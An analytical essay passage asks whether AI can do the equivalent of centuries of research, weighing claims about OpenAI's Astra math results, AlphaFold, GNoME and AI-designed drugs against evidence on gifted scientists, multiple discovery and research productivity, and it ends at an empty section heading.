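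On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and computer science by an early version of Astra. Finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens in total, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Alpöge then said a publicly available Claude model had reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours without using the internet. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the AI commentator thezvi concluded that the barrier is often just asking the right question and letting the model work on it.

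That is probably true of several of the ten, which means some problems stayed open because nobody had tried them on a model that could already solve them. But Alpöge's test used problems that somebody already knew a model could solve, and finding those among thousands of others is part of the work. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, complained in a 2026 lecture that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures.

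Problem 1 on Bloom's list is harder to dismiss as neglected. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum, as in 1, 2, 4, 8. Erdős, who called it perhaps his first serious problem, conjectured in 1931 that the largest number in a set of *n* members must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest number was about 22 per cent of 2^*n*. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2^*n* as one likes. Its cheaper successful attempt took 27 hours.

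The problem had been open for 95 years, but mathematicians divide their time among many questions. Even a famous one may have had only a few dozen researcher-years of direct effort, far short of a million, though nobody seems to have counted. The proof may also prove less novel than its result suggests. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a famously difficult problem can be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. Bloom has already restated Astra's argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural.

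Navier–Stokes was also a famous problem, and people were already close to solving it. Martin Hairer, a mathematician in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone expected it would be the next Millennium problem solved. The agents may have saved years of human work, but it's hard to argue that they saved centuries.

A third Millennium problem had a different history. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and the first part of the problem is to prove that the theory is mathematically consistent. OpenAI claimed a proof on 26 October. On 10 November, a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI said it was satisfied with the proof, though its members don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page argument. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten explains that the proof builds on a very complicated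 programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. Witten saw no obvious obstacle in the programme and believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s.

By that estimate, the problem needed a greater quantity of work, though very few people could have done work of Balaban's quality. The second part of the problem is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles. The new proof doesn't help with that part, and Witten knows of no earlier work that would give an AI system a comparable start. He said that, at the risk of sounding foolish, he guessed a solution was "pretty far off".

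## Protein structure prediction and the laboratory years it is said to have saved

Mathematicians can check a proof on a computer, but biologists usually have to do laboratory experiments to find out whether they are right. AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, can predict a protein's three-dimensional shape without anyone doing the experiment. Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, described this as "kind of like a billion years of PhD time done in one year" in a 2025 lecture quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI*.

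A transcript of *This 60-Minute Demis Hassabis Lecture Will Teach You More About AI* (2026) gives the arithmetic behind the remark. Biologists had told Hassabis that, as a rule of thumb, finding the structure of one protein takes a student's entire doctorate, or four to five years. Scientists know of about 200 million proteins, and DeepMind predicted structures for all of them in about a year.

200 million structures × 5 years = 1 billion years

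At four years each, the total is 800 million years. Either figure is hundreds of times the million years in the claim about slightly smarter researchers, so AlphaFold looks like an ideal example.

### Levinthal's estimate

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does in the body. Reading the order of the amino acids from DNA is cheap, but finding the shape is expensive, so for about fifty years biologists looked for a way to predict it from the order alone.

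In the 1960s the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein could not find its own shape by trying every possibility. Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, give the usual version of his argument. A chain of 101 amino acids has 100 links. If each link can take three positions, the number of possible shapes is

3^100 ≈ 5 × 10^47

Real proteins fold in seconds or less, but a protein that tried 10^13 shapes a second would need about 10^27 years to try every possible shape, far longer than the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10^10 years. *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis's Nobel lecture (2024), gives an even larger estimate of the number of shapes, 10^300 for a typical protein.

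Zwanzig and his co-authors explained this with a simple model in which each link flips at random between right and wrong positions, but wrong positions have slightly higher energy. The folding time grows roughly as (1 + *K*)^*N*, where *N* is the number of links and *K* is the ratio of wrong to right positions that a single link would settle into. If right and wrong positions have the same energy, *K* is 2 and the time grows as 3^100, as Levinthal said. If the difference is about twice the typical energy of the molecules' random motion, *K* falls to 0.27. The time then grows as 1.27^100, and the chain folds in about a second. As in the problem of 145 steps, a modest change at each step changes the total enormously.

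The 10^27 years don't measure the work AlphaFold saved, because neither proteins nor biologists ever searched that way. Biologists spend months or years determining a protein's structure, either by growing a crystal of the protein and scattering X-rays off it or by freezing the protein and photographing it with an electron microscope.

### How AlphaFold 2 arrives at a structure

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) explains that AlphaFold first searches databases of billions of protein sequences for relatives of the protein, such as versions from other species, and lines them up. These relatives contain clues about the protein's shape because, as *Starting at Go* explains, amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as species evolve, even if they are far apart along the chain. If one becomes bulkier, for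 example, its neighbour may have to become smaller to make room.

The program keeps two tables, one of the related sequences and one of what it has inferred about each pair of amino acids. It passes them through 48 neural network blocks, which use each table to update the other. The blocks also process amino acids three at a time, because the distances between them have to be consistent. For example, if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C.

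Another part of the network converts the tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a separate piece, starts them all at the same point, and moves and rotates them into place. The pieces can break the chain at this stage, so the network can correct one region without shifting all the others. The program then feeds its answer back in and repeats the process, making four passes in all. It also estimates how reliable each part of the answer is.

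To see how the network reached its predictions, Jumper and colleagues extracted a structure after every block, which gave 192 successive predictions per protein. After the first few, the predictions usually improved smoothly. The network found the right structure for some proteins almost at once, but for a difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it rearranged the parts until nearly the end. Predicting the structure of a protein with 384 amino acids takes about a minute on one graphics processor.

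DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest held every two years. Teams try to predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median error for the chain's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), which is less than the width of a carbon atom, about 1.4 ångströms. The next best entry had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. *Deep Learning-Based Advances in Protein Structure Prediction* gives AlphaFold 2's median score as 92.4 out of 100. Biologists had told Hassabis that predictions scoring 90 would be about as accurate as experiments.

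### What the billion years leave out

Few of the 200 million structures would ever have come from a laboratory. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, put the cost of solving one at around $100,000 or more. At that price, 200 million would cost $20 trillion, which nobody would have paid. Hassabis said in his lecture that many of the structures would never have been found, especially those from less-studied organisms. This is a point in AlphaFold's favour, as he intended, but work that nobody would have done can't count as time saved.

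A more realistic estimate starts from what laboratories were actually doing. According to Hill and Stein, they have solved about 130,000 different structures since the early 1970s, an average of roughly 2,500 a year. Suppose AlphaFold had made ten years of that work unnecessary. At five years per structure, it would have saved about 125,000 researcher-years, or one eight-thousandth of a billion. (Laboratories work faster now than in the 1970s, so the real figure would be a few times higher.)

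The sum also counts every prediction as equal to an experiment. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions with structures from X-ray experiments and grouped the results by AlphaFold's confidence in each amino acid.

| AlphaFold's confidence, out of 100 | Median error | Share with an error over 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90 | 0.6 ångströms | 10% |
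| 80 to 90 | 1.1 ångströms | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 ångströms | 33% |
| Under 70 | 3.5 ångströms | 77% |

Two experiments on different crystals of the same protein typically differ by 0.3 ångströms, so even the best predictions have about twice the error of a repeat experiment. In human proteins, only 36 per cent of amino acids fall in the top row. Many of the rest probably belong to stretches with no fixed shape, which an experiment often wouldn't reveal either.

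The predictions also leave out any drug or other small molecule attached to the protein, which is often what a drug designer most wants to see. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and confirming the details by experiment. A prediction can save years for a biologist who needs only a rough shape, but it saves only part of the work for one who needs the exact position of a few atoms.

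### The laboratory work behind the program

Others had tried to calculate protein shapes from the laws of physics, which Jumper and colleagues note proved very difficult even for proteins of moderate size. AlphaFold 2 instead learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where laboratories have deposited structures since the 1970s. Hassabis said in his Nobel lecture that the archive held about 170,000 structures. By his rule of thumb of five years each, that is about 850,000 researcher-years.

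So people had to do most of a million years of work by hand before AlphaFold could do what Hassabis calls a billion years of it. The true figure is surely lower, because some structures took much less than five years and many proteins have more than one entry. Counting only the 100,000 or so different proteins that Jumper and colleagues mention, at five years each, gives 500,000 years.

In a published conversation, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis describes about 150,000 structures as "just about enough data", so far fewer might not have been enough. In 1990 the archive held only around 500, and an equally clever team would probably have failed then. The program also depends on decades of DNA sequencing, since its accuracy drops sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives.

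But the data weren't enough on their own. The archive is public, so every team in the 2020 contest could use it. But the next best entry still made errors nearly three times as large as DeepMind's. Before DeepMind first took part in 2018, the winning scores on the hardest proteins had barely improved in a decade. This is good evidence that a better method can achieve what more years of similar work do not.

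The number of years DeepMind saved the field is harder to estimate. David Baker's group at the University of Washington heard an outline of the method in late 2020, and by the following summer it had built a program, RoseTTAFold, that came close to the same accuracy. Other researchers could evidently understand and use the ideas once they heard them. Without DeepMind, they might have needed several more years, or perhaps a decade or two, but thousands of years seems implausible.

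### Experiments since AlphaFold

Hill and Stein found no noticeable decline in the number of protein structures that laboratories solved after DeepMind released its first large set of AlphaFold predictions in July 2021. If AlphaFold had replaced laboratory work, that number should have fallen. They also found little sign that biologists had moved to the proteins AlphaFold predicts badly. They suggest that some scientists may simply prefer to keep doing the work they were trained to do, so the lack of change doesn't prove that all the experiments are still necessary.

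Biologists do use the predictions in their experiments. Converting an X-ray measurement into a structure is easier with a similar structure as a starting point. *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, a summary of Hill and Stein's work by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the use of such starting points rose by 21 percentage points for proteins that resembled nothing already solved.

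Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found a much larger effect. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures, compared with other structural biology research. They published only 2.5 per cent more papers. The study comes from the Innovation Growth Lab, which acknowledges support from Google DeepMind but says it kept full control of the methods and the report.

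The two studies can both be right. If the most productive biologists were the quickest to adopt AlphaFold, its users would submit more structures than other biologists even if the total stayed the same. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to allow for this by matching researchers with similar records, but they describe their results as associations. Hill and Stein's count covers the whole field, so it is better evidence of whether AlphaFold has increased the total.

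The clearest benefit has been to research that uses structures. Hill and Stein found that basic research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. That is a substantial change in what biologists study, though some of it may be effort that moved from one group to the other. They found no similar increase in early tests of possible drugs against the newly predicted proteins, but their data on these tests are noisy, cover only three years and exclude tests that companies keep private.

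### Drugs from AI programs

Drugs designed with AI began to produce meaningful results in patients in 2025. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design the molecule. Getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months. In a trial of 71 patients, reported in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety.

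Other results were mixed. In May 2025, Recursion abandoned REC-994, an existing compound it had identified with its software as a possible treatment for a disease of blood vessels in the brain, because longer treatment did not confirm the early signs of benefit. In December, Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, had succeeded in two large final-stage trials. Its designers relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI-designed drug depends on the definition. Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded to build on AlphaFold, was still doing preclinical testing of its compounds in 2026, according to the profile published with his lecture transcript.

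An earlier count suggests that AI has so far helped more with drugs' safety than with their effectiveness. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered drugs passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, compared with a historical rate of roughly half. About 40 per cent passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, much the same as other drugs. Only about ten drugs had reached that phase, so the 40 per cent figure could easily change.

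Hassabis's account of which problems suit AI helps explain why protein structures suited it better than drugs do. He looks for a huge number of possible answers, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. Predicting protein structures met all three conditions. Predicting whether a drug will help a patient meets the first, but researchers have no archive of 170,000 comparable trials to learn from, and nobody can accurately simulate a human body.

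### DeepMind's 800 years of crystals

In November 2023 DeepMind made a similar claim about materials. It said its neural network GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". GNoME was trained to predict whether a crystal will be stable, meaning that it would not break down into other compounds. DeepMind put forward the most stable crystals, about 380,000, as candidates for laboratories to make.

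Earlier computer searches had found about 28,000 stable crystals in a decade. At that pace, finding 2.2 million would take 786 years, which is one way to get a figure near 800. If DeepMind did something like this, it was comparing one computer search with another, not measuring laboratory years. Outside laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, which is good evidence that the predictions can be right, but those are only 0.2 per cent of the 380,000.

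The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in a 2024 article in *Chemistry of Materials* and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the entries were minor variations on known compounds. In others, the atoms were placed in a strict order, though in a real crystal they would probably be mixed at random. More than 18,000 contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, so they are unlikely to be useful in practice. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to calling the crystals materials when nobody had shown that they could do anything.

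Their criticism is fair about usefulness, which GNoME was not built to predict. A longer list of candidates helps only if a shortage of candidates was holding researchers back. If chemists already had more plausible compounds than they could make and test, GNoME added to the backlog. The case for AlphaFold is stronger because many biologists were already waiting for the structure of a particular protein.

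### Kelly's objection and Amodei's answer

Both cases bear on Kevin Kelly's objection to "thinkism". In his 2008 essay he argued that physicists a thousand times smarter would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take months or years because nobody can hurry a cell's metabolism. Simulations don't remove the difficulty, in his view, because they run faster than reality only by leaving things out, and someone then has to check them against reality.

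AlphaFold partly supports Kelly. It needed half a century of experiments, and biologists are still running more. But he underestimated how much a good method can predict from existing experiments. AlphaFold used about 150,000 measured structures to produce 200 million predictions, more than 1,300 for each measurement, and many are accurate enough to use. It leaves out nearly all the physics of folding, as Kelly said a fast simulation must, but for many purposes this hasn't mattered.

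Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the same question in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asked how much each further gain in intelligence is worth when other things are also in short supply, and listed five limits:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and so do experiments on them.
- Some fields lack data. Particle physicists already have clever theories, but too few measurements to choose between them.
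- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict very far ahead.
- People impose constraints, including laws, clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits.
- Physical laws can't be broken.

Amodei accepts most of what Kelly says about the short run, but argues that intelligence makes it possible to get around many of these limits over time. Better researchers might design an experiment in a dish that replaces one in live animals, or an instrument that collects far more data from each sample. He expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

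This is a speed-up of about ten times, which the waiting limit of 1/*w* allows only if unavoidable waiting takes up no more than a tenth of the time. Kelly would presumably say the share is much higher, and neither he nor Amodei measured it. Their views are closer than they seem, though, because even Amodei's optimistic forecast is a hundred thousand times smaller than a speed-up of a million.

### A ten-year drug programme

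Hassabis told his Cambridge audience that a drug takes ten years to develop on average, and that he hoped to cut this to months or even weeks. Suppose six of the ten years go on clinical trials and the other four on finding and designing the drug. The share of waiting is then 0.6, and the greatest possible speed-up from faster thinking is 1/0.6, or about 1.7 times. If researchers did the first four years' work a thousand times faster, it would take a day and a half, and the patients would still get the drug after six years. (This is generous, because those four years also include laboratory and animal tests.)

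Better thinking could do more, because only about one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches the market. The table assumes that a company tries one drug after another until one succeeds, and that failures take as long as successes.

| Improvement | Years per drug tried | Chance of success | Expected years per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| Instant design | 6 | 10% | 60 |
| Better choice of drugs | 10 | 50% | 20 |
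| Both | 6 | 50% | 12 |

Real companies try many drugs at once and drop most failures early, so the last column is better read as years of work than as calendar years. Even so, choosing better drugs saves twice as much as designing them instantly. With perfect choice and instant design, each success would still take six years, compared with the original hundred.

Getting below six years requires shorter trials. Amodei argues that many are slow because the drugs barely work, and weaker drugs do need larger trials. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit is inversely proportional to the square of its size. A drug that improves patients' condition by 0.2 standard deviations needs about 400 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, while one that improves it by 0.8 needs about 25. Recruiting 50 patients is much quicker than recruiting 800. But a drug meant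 to prevent heart attacks over five years still needs five years of observation, unless doctors can find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result.

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows how quick a trial can be when the benefit is large. The company enrolled about 30,000 volunteers. Of the 95 who had fallen ill by the first analysis, 90 had received the placebo and five the vaccine. Money, urgency and a fast-spreading virus also helped. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and US regulators authorized the vaccine about 340 days later, in December. Moderna had settled on the design in the first two days, so designing it instantly would have saved only two days.

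## Gifted scientists compared with more scientists

Scientists differ in ability, and there are far more of them than there were a century ago, so the history of science provides evidence on both quality and quantity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Three Ways to Advance Science*, put the two on one scale. He imagined a cheap, safe drug that improved all-round mental performance by 1 per cent. Hardly anyone would notice the gain in a single person, but suppose all of the world's 10 million scientists took it:

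10,000,000 × 1% = 100,000

Science would speed up about as much as if 100,000 scientists had joined. Bostrom added that not even an Einstein or a Darwin could have such a great impact.

This assumes that a scientist's output is proportional to ability, and it ignores the parallel penalty among the extra 100,000 scientists. If output is proportional to ability, a 1 per cent gain makes science 1 per cent faster, so a problem that would have taken a million years takes about 990,000. The drug would be enormously valuable because so many people would benefit, but it would not get anyone past a bottleneck much sooner.

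For a small gain to do more, output has to rise faster than ability. The physicist William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later became notorious for his views on race and intelligence, suggested in 1957 why it might. He had noticed that some researchers published many times as much as others in the same laboratory. He proposed that writing a paper takes about eight abilities, such as choosing a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop and write it up, and that their effects multiply. Someone 50 per cent better at all eight would publish about 26 times as much:

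1.5^8 ≈ 26

By the same rule, a 1 per cent gain in all eight abilities would raise output by 8 per cent, making Bostrom's drug worth over 800,000 scientists. In the problem of 145 steps with no intermediate checks, a 1 per cent rise in the chance of success at each step makes solving the whole problem about 4.2 times as likely. Nearly 1,400 abilities would have to multiply together for a 1 per cent gain in each to raise output a millionfold.

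Shockley counted papers but did not measure the eight abilities. Better evidence comes from people who took a test when they were young and later did research.

### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed 4,710 teenagers who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Contestants try six problems for up to 42 points, and the average score was 16. Each extra point went with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a mathematics doctorate, 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. If those rates hold across the whole scale, a perfect score predicts about three times as many publications as a score of zero and about six times as many citations. (These multiples are rough, because most contestants never published any mathematics.)

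The difference was much larger for the highest honours. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely as people with doctorates from the top ten departments to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule also report that points on the two hardest olympiad problems predicted a Fields Medal better than points on the other four.

The factor of fifty suggests that output can rise faster than ability, but it is uncertain because it is based on fewer than a dozen Fields Medallists, about 0.2 per cent of the contestants. The prize also goes to at most four people every four years, so a mathematician slightly better than the competition may win it without having done fifty times as much.

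High scorers might also have done well because early success gave them confidence or got them into better universities. To test this, Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants who narrowly earned a medal, or a better medal, with those who narrowly missed it. The medal made no clear difference to their later careers, though the estimates are imprecise. The researchers leave open how much of a high score comes from innate ability and how much from practice.

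Opportunity made a large difference. Contestants from low-income countries later produced 34 per cent fewer publications and 56 per cent fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. In the regressions, this difference is about as large as the effect of scoring 12 points lower.

### Differences within the top 1 per cent

In 1921 the psychologist Lewis Terman began a study of young people with high IQs. Few of them became distinguished scientists, and Terman turned down two future Nobel laureates, Shockley (whose IQ of 129 was too low) and the physicist Luis Alvarez. *How to raise a genius* (Clynes, 2016) recounts that the psychologist Julian Stanley thought a test of mathematical reasoning would have identified both men. In 1972 he gave 450 bright children aged 12 to 14 the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam for students several years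 older. A test for their own age would not have shown which were the most able, because nearly all would have scored close to full marks.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has tracked some 5,000 people. In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) divided over 2,300 of its members, all in the top 1 per cent of ability, into four groups by their SAT scores at age 13. More than 25 years later, about 13 per cent of the top group held a patent, compared with about 5 per cent of the bottom group and 1 per cent of the general population. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no threshold beyond which more ability stops mattering.

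The evidence for that conclusion is good, but it does not show that the benefits rise more steeply towards the top. Clynes reports that people in the top 1 per cent earn advanced degrees at about 25 times the general rate, and that those in the top 0.01 per cent earn doctorates at about 50 times the general rate. The second group is a hundred times rarer but only about twice as likely to succeed by this measure. Doctorates may hide some of the difference, since even the most gifted people usually earn only one. Lubinski and Benbow also describe two groups selected for mathematical or verbal scores in the top 0.01 per cent. In these groups, 15 and 9 per cent held a patent, much the same as in the top quarter of the larger sample. However, these figures do not measure how important the patents were.

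Better education doesn't fully explain these results. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* compared 1,586 members of the study with others whose highest degree was at the same level. Those who scored higher at 13 were still more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. But Clynes also reports that children who skipped a school year were 60 per cent more likely to earn a doctorate or patent than equally able children who did not. Motivation could explain some of that gap, since keen children may be more likely to skip a year.

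Clynes also writes that SAT scores accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in people's patents and publications, and tests of spatial ability for another 7.6 per cent. These figures are easy to misread because, according to Lubinski and Benbow, the analysis predicted which of four kinds of work people had produced, such as patents or publications in medicine, and not how much they produced.

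Test scores also have no natural zero, so a 1 per cent gain in ability is undefined. Someone who scores 20 points at the olympiad is not twice as able as someone who scores 10. The two studies can compare the output of people with different scores, and the difference is usually a few times, not thousands of times.

### After a leading scientist dies

If leading scientists are hard to replace, research should suffer when one dies unexpectedly. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They compared these co-authors with similar researchers whose eminent collaborators were still alive. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The eminent scientists had 47 co-authors on average, so each death removed roughly the output of two to four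 researchers, in addition to the scientist's own work.

The fall was steeper for co-authors who worked on topics closely related to the star's, but no steeper when the star had good connections to the main US funder of medical research. Azoulay and colleagues therefore think the co-authors had lost a source of ideas rather than influence. MIT News reports that the decline did not appear until several years after the star's death, which also suggests that it was not simply due to the disruption of current projects.

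*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) later examined how the deaths of 452 star scientists affected whole subfields. After a star's death, the star's collaborators published less in the subfield, while outsiders who had never worked with the star published markedly more. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be among the most highly cited. The study found little sign that stars had used their control of money or journals to keep others out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Fewer of them entered after a star's death when the star's collaborators formed a close group or controlled funding and publication.

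A gifted scientist can therefore be hard to replace because they make collaborators more productive. But they can also discourage people who would have taken the subject in a better direction, so a field may do well without them. These stars came from roughly the top 5 per cent of life scientists, so the results are weak evidence about someone as unusual as Einstein. The researchers also warn against applying the 2019 findings to subjects organised very differently, such as pure mathematics.

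### The argument from Einstein

In 1905, while working full-time at the Swiss patent office, Einstein proposed that light comes in separate quanta, explained the random motion of particles in a liquid and published the special theory of relativity. The forum post *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that he was only a bit better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections, yet made key discoveries much faster than the rest of theoretical physics combined. His brain did not need three times as much training as an ordinary professor's. The post concludes that near Einstein's level, a small gain in intelligence can determine which problems a mind can solve, and that AI systems might improve abruptly when they reach that level.

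For illustration, the post compares a great physics professor, 5.4 standard deviations above the average, with an Einstein at 6.4. If ability follows a normal distribution even at these extremes, and only people above a certain level can solve a given problem, the world has to wait until someone that able is born. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, the average waits are as follows.

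| Standard deviations above average | How rare | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 1 in 30 million | 3 months |
| 6.4 | 1 in 13 billion | 99 years |
| 7.4 | 1 in 15 trillion | 113,000 years |
| 7.7 | 1 in 147 trillion | 1.1 million years |

On these assumptions, the million-year claim can be literally true. A problem that needed someone 1.3 standard deviations above the post's Einstein would probably remain unsolved for about a million years, unless people found another way to produce such a mind. But nobody knows whether the normal distribution holds that far from the average. The claim also assumes a sharp threshold of ability, but less able people might still solve the problem through luck, teamwork or an easier method.

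One reader of the post replied that Einstein's advantage came more from creativity and traits such as a willingness to pursue unfashionable ideas than from raw brainpower. If so, he is poor evidence about what a small gain in *general* intelligence would do. Another reader pointed out that anyone slightly ahead of all other physicists will make many discoveries first. Einstein could have a long list of discoveries even if his rivals were only a year or two behind on each one. To judge how much he mattered, we need to know how long other physicists would have taken to make the same discoveries.

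### Discoveries made more than once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, for example, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 cases, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 34 had more than three. In about a fifth of the cases he analysed, the discoveries were all made within a single year, while in about a third they were spread over ten years or more.

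Merton still thought great scientists mattered. He counted at least 32 discoveries by the physicist Lord Kelvin that about 30 other people, between them, also made. So it took about 30 scientists, some nearly as eminent as Kelvin, to duplicate this part of his work. This gives only a rough estimate of how many scientists match one great one, because those 30 people also did a great deal of other work.

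These lists are biased because they leave out any discovery that only one person could have made. But scientists usually stop looking for a result once somebody has published it, so a discovery with one discoverer doesn't prove that others would have failed to make it.

The historian Derek de Solla Price compared discoveries to ripe apples. If 1,000 people each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples, about 184 apples will have two people reaching for them and 61 will have three, which is close to the 179 double and 51 triple discoveries that Merton counted. About 368 apples will have nobody reaching for them. In this model, some discoveries are delayed only because nobody happens to try them, and more scientists would shorten the delay. The model doesn't cover discoveries that are too hard for the scientists to make.

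### How long relativity would have waited

Special relativity was probably close to discovery in 1905. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had published its main equations the year before. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré improved them in 1905 and had already stated the principle of relativity, though he kept the ether, the invisible medium that was supposed to carry light. Near the end of his life, Einstein wrote that the theory had been ripe for discovery. Without him, it might have taken another two to ten years.

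Einstein's theory of gravity, general relativity, is a more difficult case. The mathematician David Hilbert submitted his own paper on its equations in November 1915, within days of Einstein. But Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture on the theory that summer and was building on his ideas, so this was not an independent discovery. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a simpler rival theory, which could not account for the orbit of Mercury and implied that the Sun does not bend starlight. Physicists would have known that something was wrong with it once they measured the bending, if not before.

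Without Einstein, physicists might also have reached general relativity through particle physics. In 1939 Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli wrote down equations for the kind of particle that would carry gravity. Over the next few decades, several physicists showed that making such equations consistent leads to Einstein's theory. They already knew the theory, which must have helped. It seems reasonable to think that without Einstein it would have come about 25 to 50 years later. His collaborator Leopold Infeld recalled that Einstein said in the late 1930s that he doubted anyone else would have found the theory by then.

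If the delay had been 50 years, with 20 physicists working on gravity at any time, the theory would have taken 1,000 researcher-years. Einstein took eight years from his first idea for it in 1907 to its completion, so the ratio would be about 125 to one. The figure of 20 is a guess, but even 200 physicists would give only 1,250 to one. That is a very large advantage for one person, but it is 800 times smaller than a million to one. Waiting can also be useful because other people's work supplies the missing idea, and in this case much of the help would have come from progress in quantum physics unrelated to gravity.

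### Eighteen times as many researchers

The number of scientists has grown greatly since Einstein's time. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb asked what the extra effort had achieved in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They used the definition

research productivity = growth rate / number of researchers

and estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

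Bloom and his co-authors' best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That growth rate, about 35 per cent a year, stayed roughly constant from the early 1970s to 2014. Maintaining it took about 18 times as many researchers at the end of that period as at the start, so research productivity fell by a factor of about 18, or nearly 7 per cent a year. They found similar declines in farming and medicine, and estimated that research productivity in the US economy as a whole halves about every 13 years.

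Agarwal and Gaule mention this decline as a reason to study who becomes a researcher, and the arithmetic suggests why that might matter. If output is proportional to ability, researchers would need 18 times the ability to make up for the extra people. If Shockley's eight abilities multiply, being 44 per cent better at each would be enough. In the problem of 145 steps with no checks, a 2 per cent gain in the success rate of each step would be enough. Nobody has shown which of these cases is most like making chips.

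Later work has questioned how the decline should be interpreted:

- Thomas Philippon argued in 2022 that productivity tends to grow by constant amounts, not constant percentages. A constant amount is a shrinking percentage of a growing total, so research can look less productive even when each year adds as much as the last. This can explain only part of the decline, because the number of researchers also grew.
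- Teresa Fort and colleagues (2025) followed US firms over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen. They found a fairly stable link between patents and growth, but a decline in growth unrelated to patenting. In their view, growth has become harder to find, but ideas have not. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, however, and firms may simply patent more readily than they used to.
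- Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that as research expanded, it drew in people who were less suited to it, so average ability fell. Part of what looks like harder problems would then be a fall in the quality of researchers.

The Moore's law result is the hardest to dismiss, because it measures physical progress directly and the increase in effort was so large. But Ekerdt and Wu's argument implies that the 18-fold increase in researchers may have been a much smaller increase in talent.

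### Chollet's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

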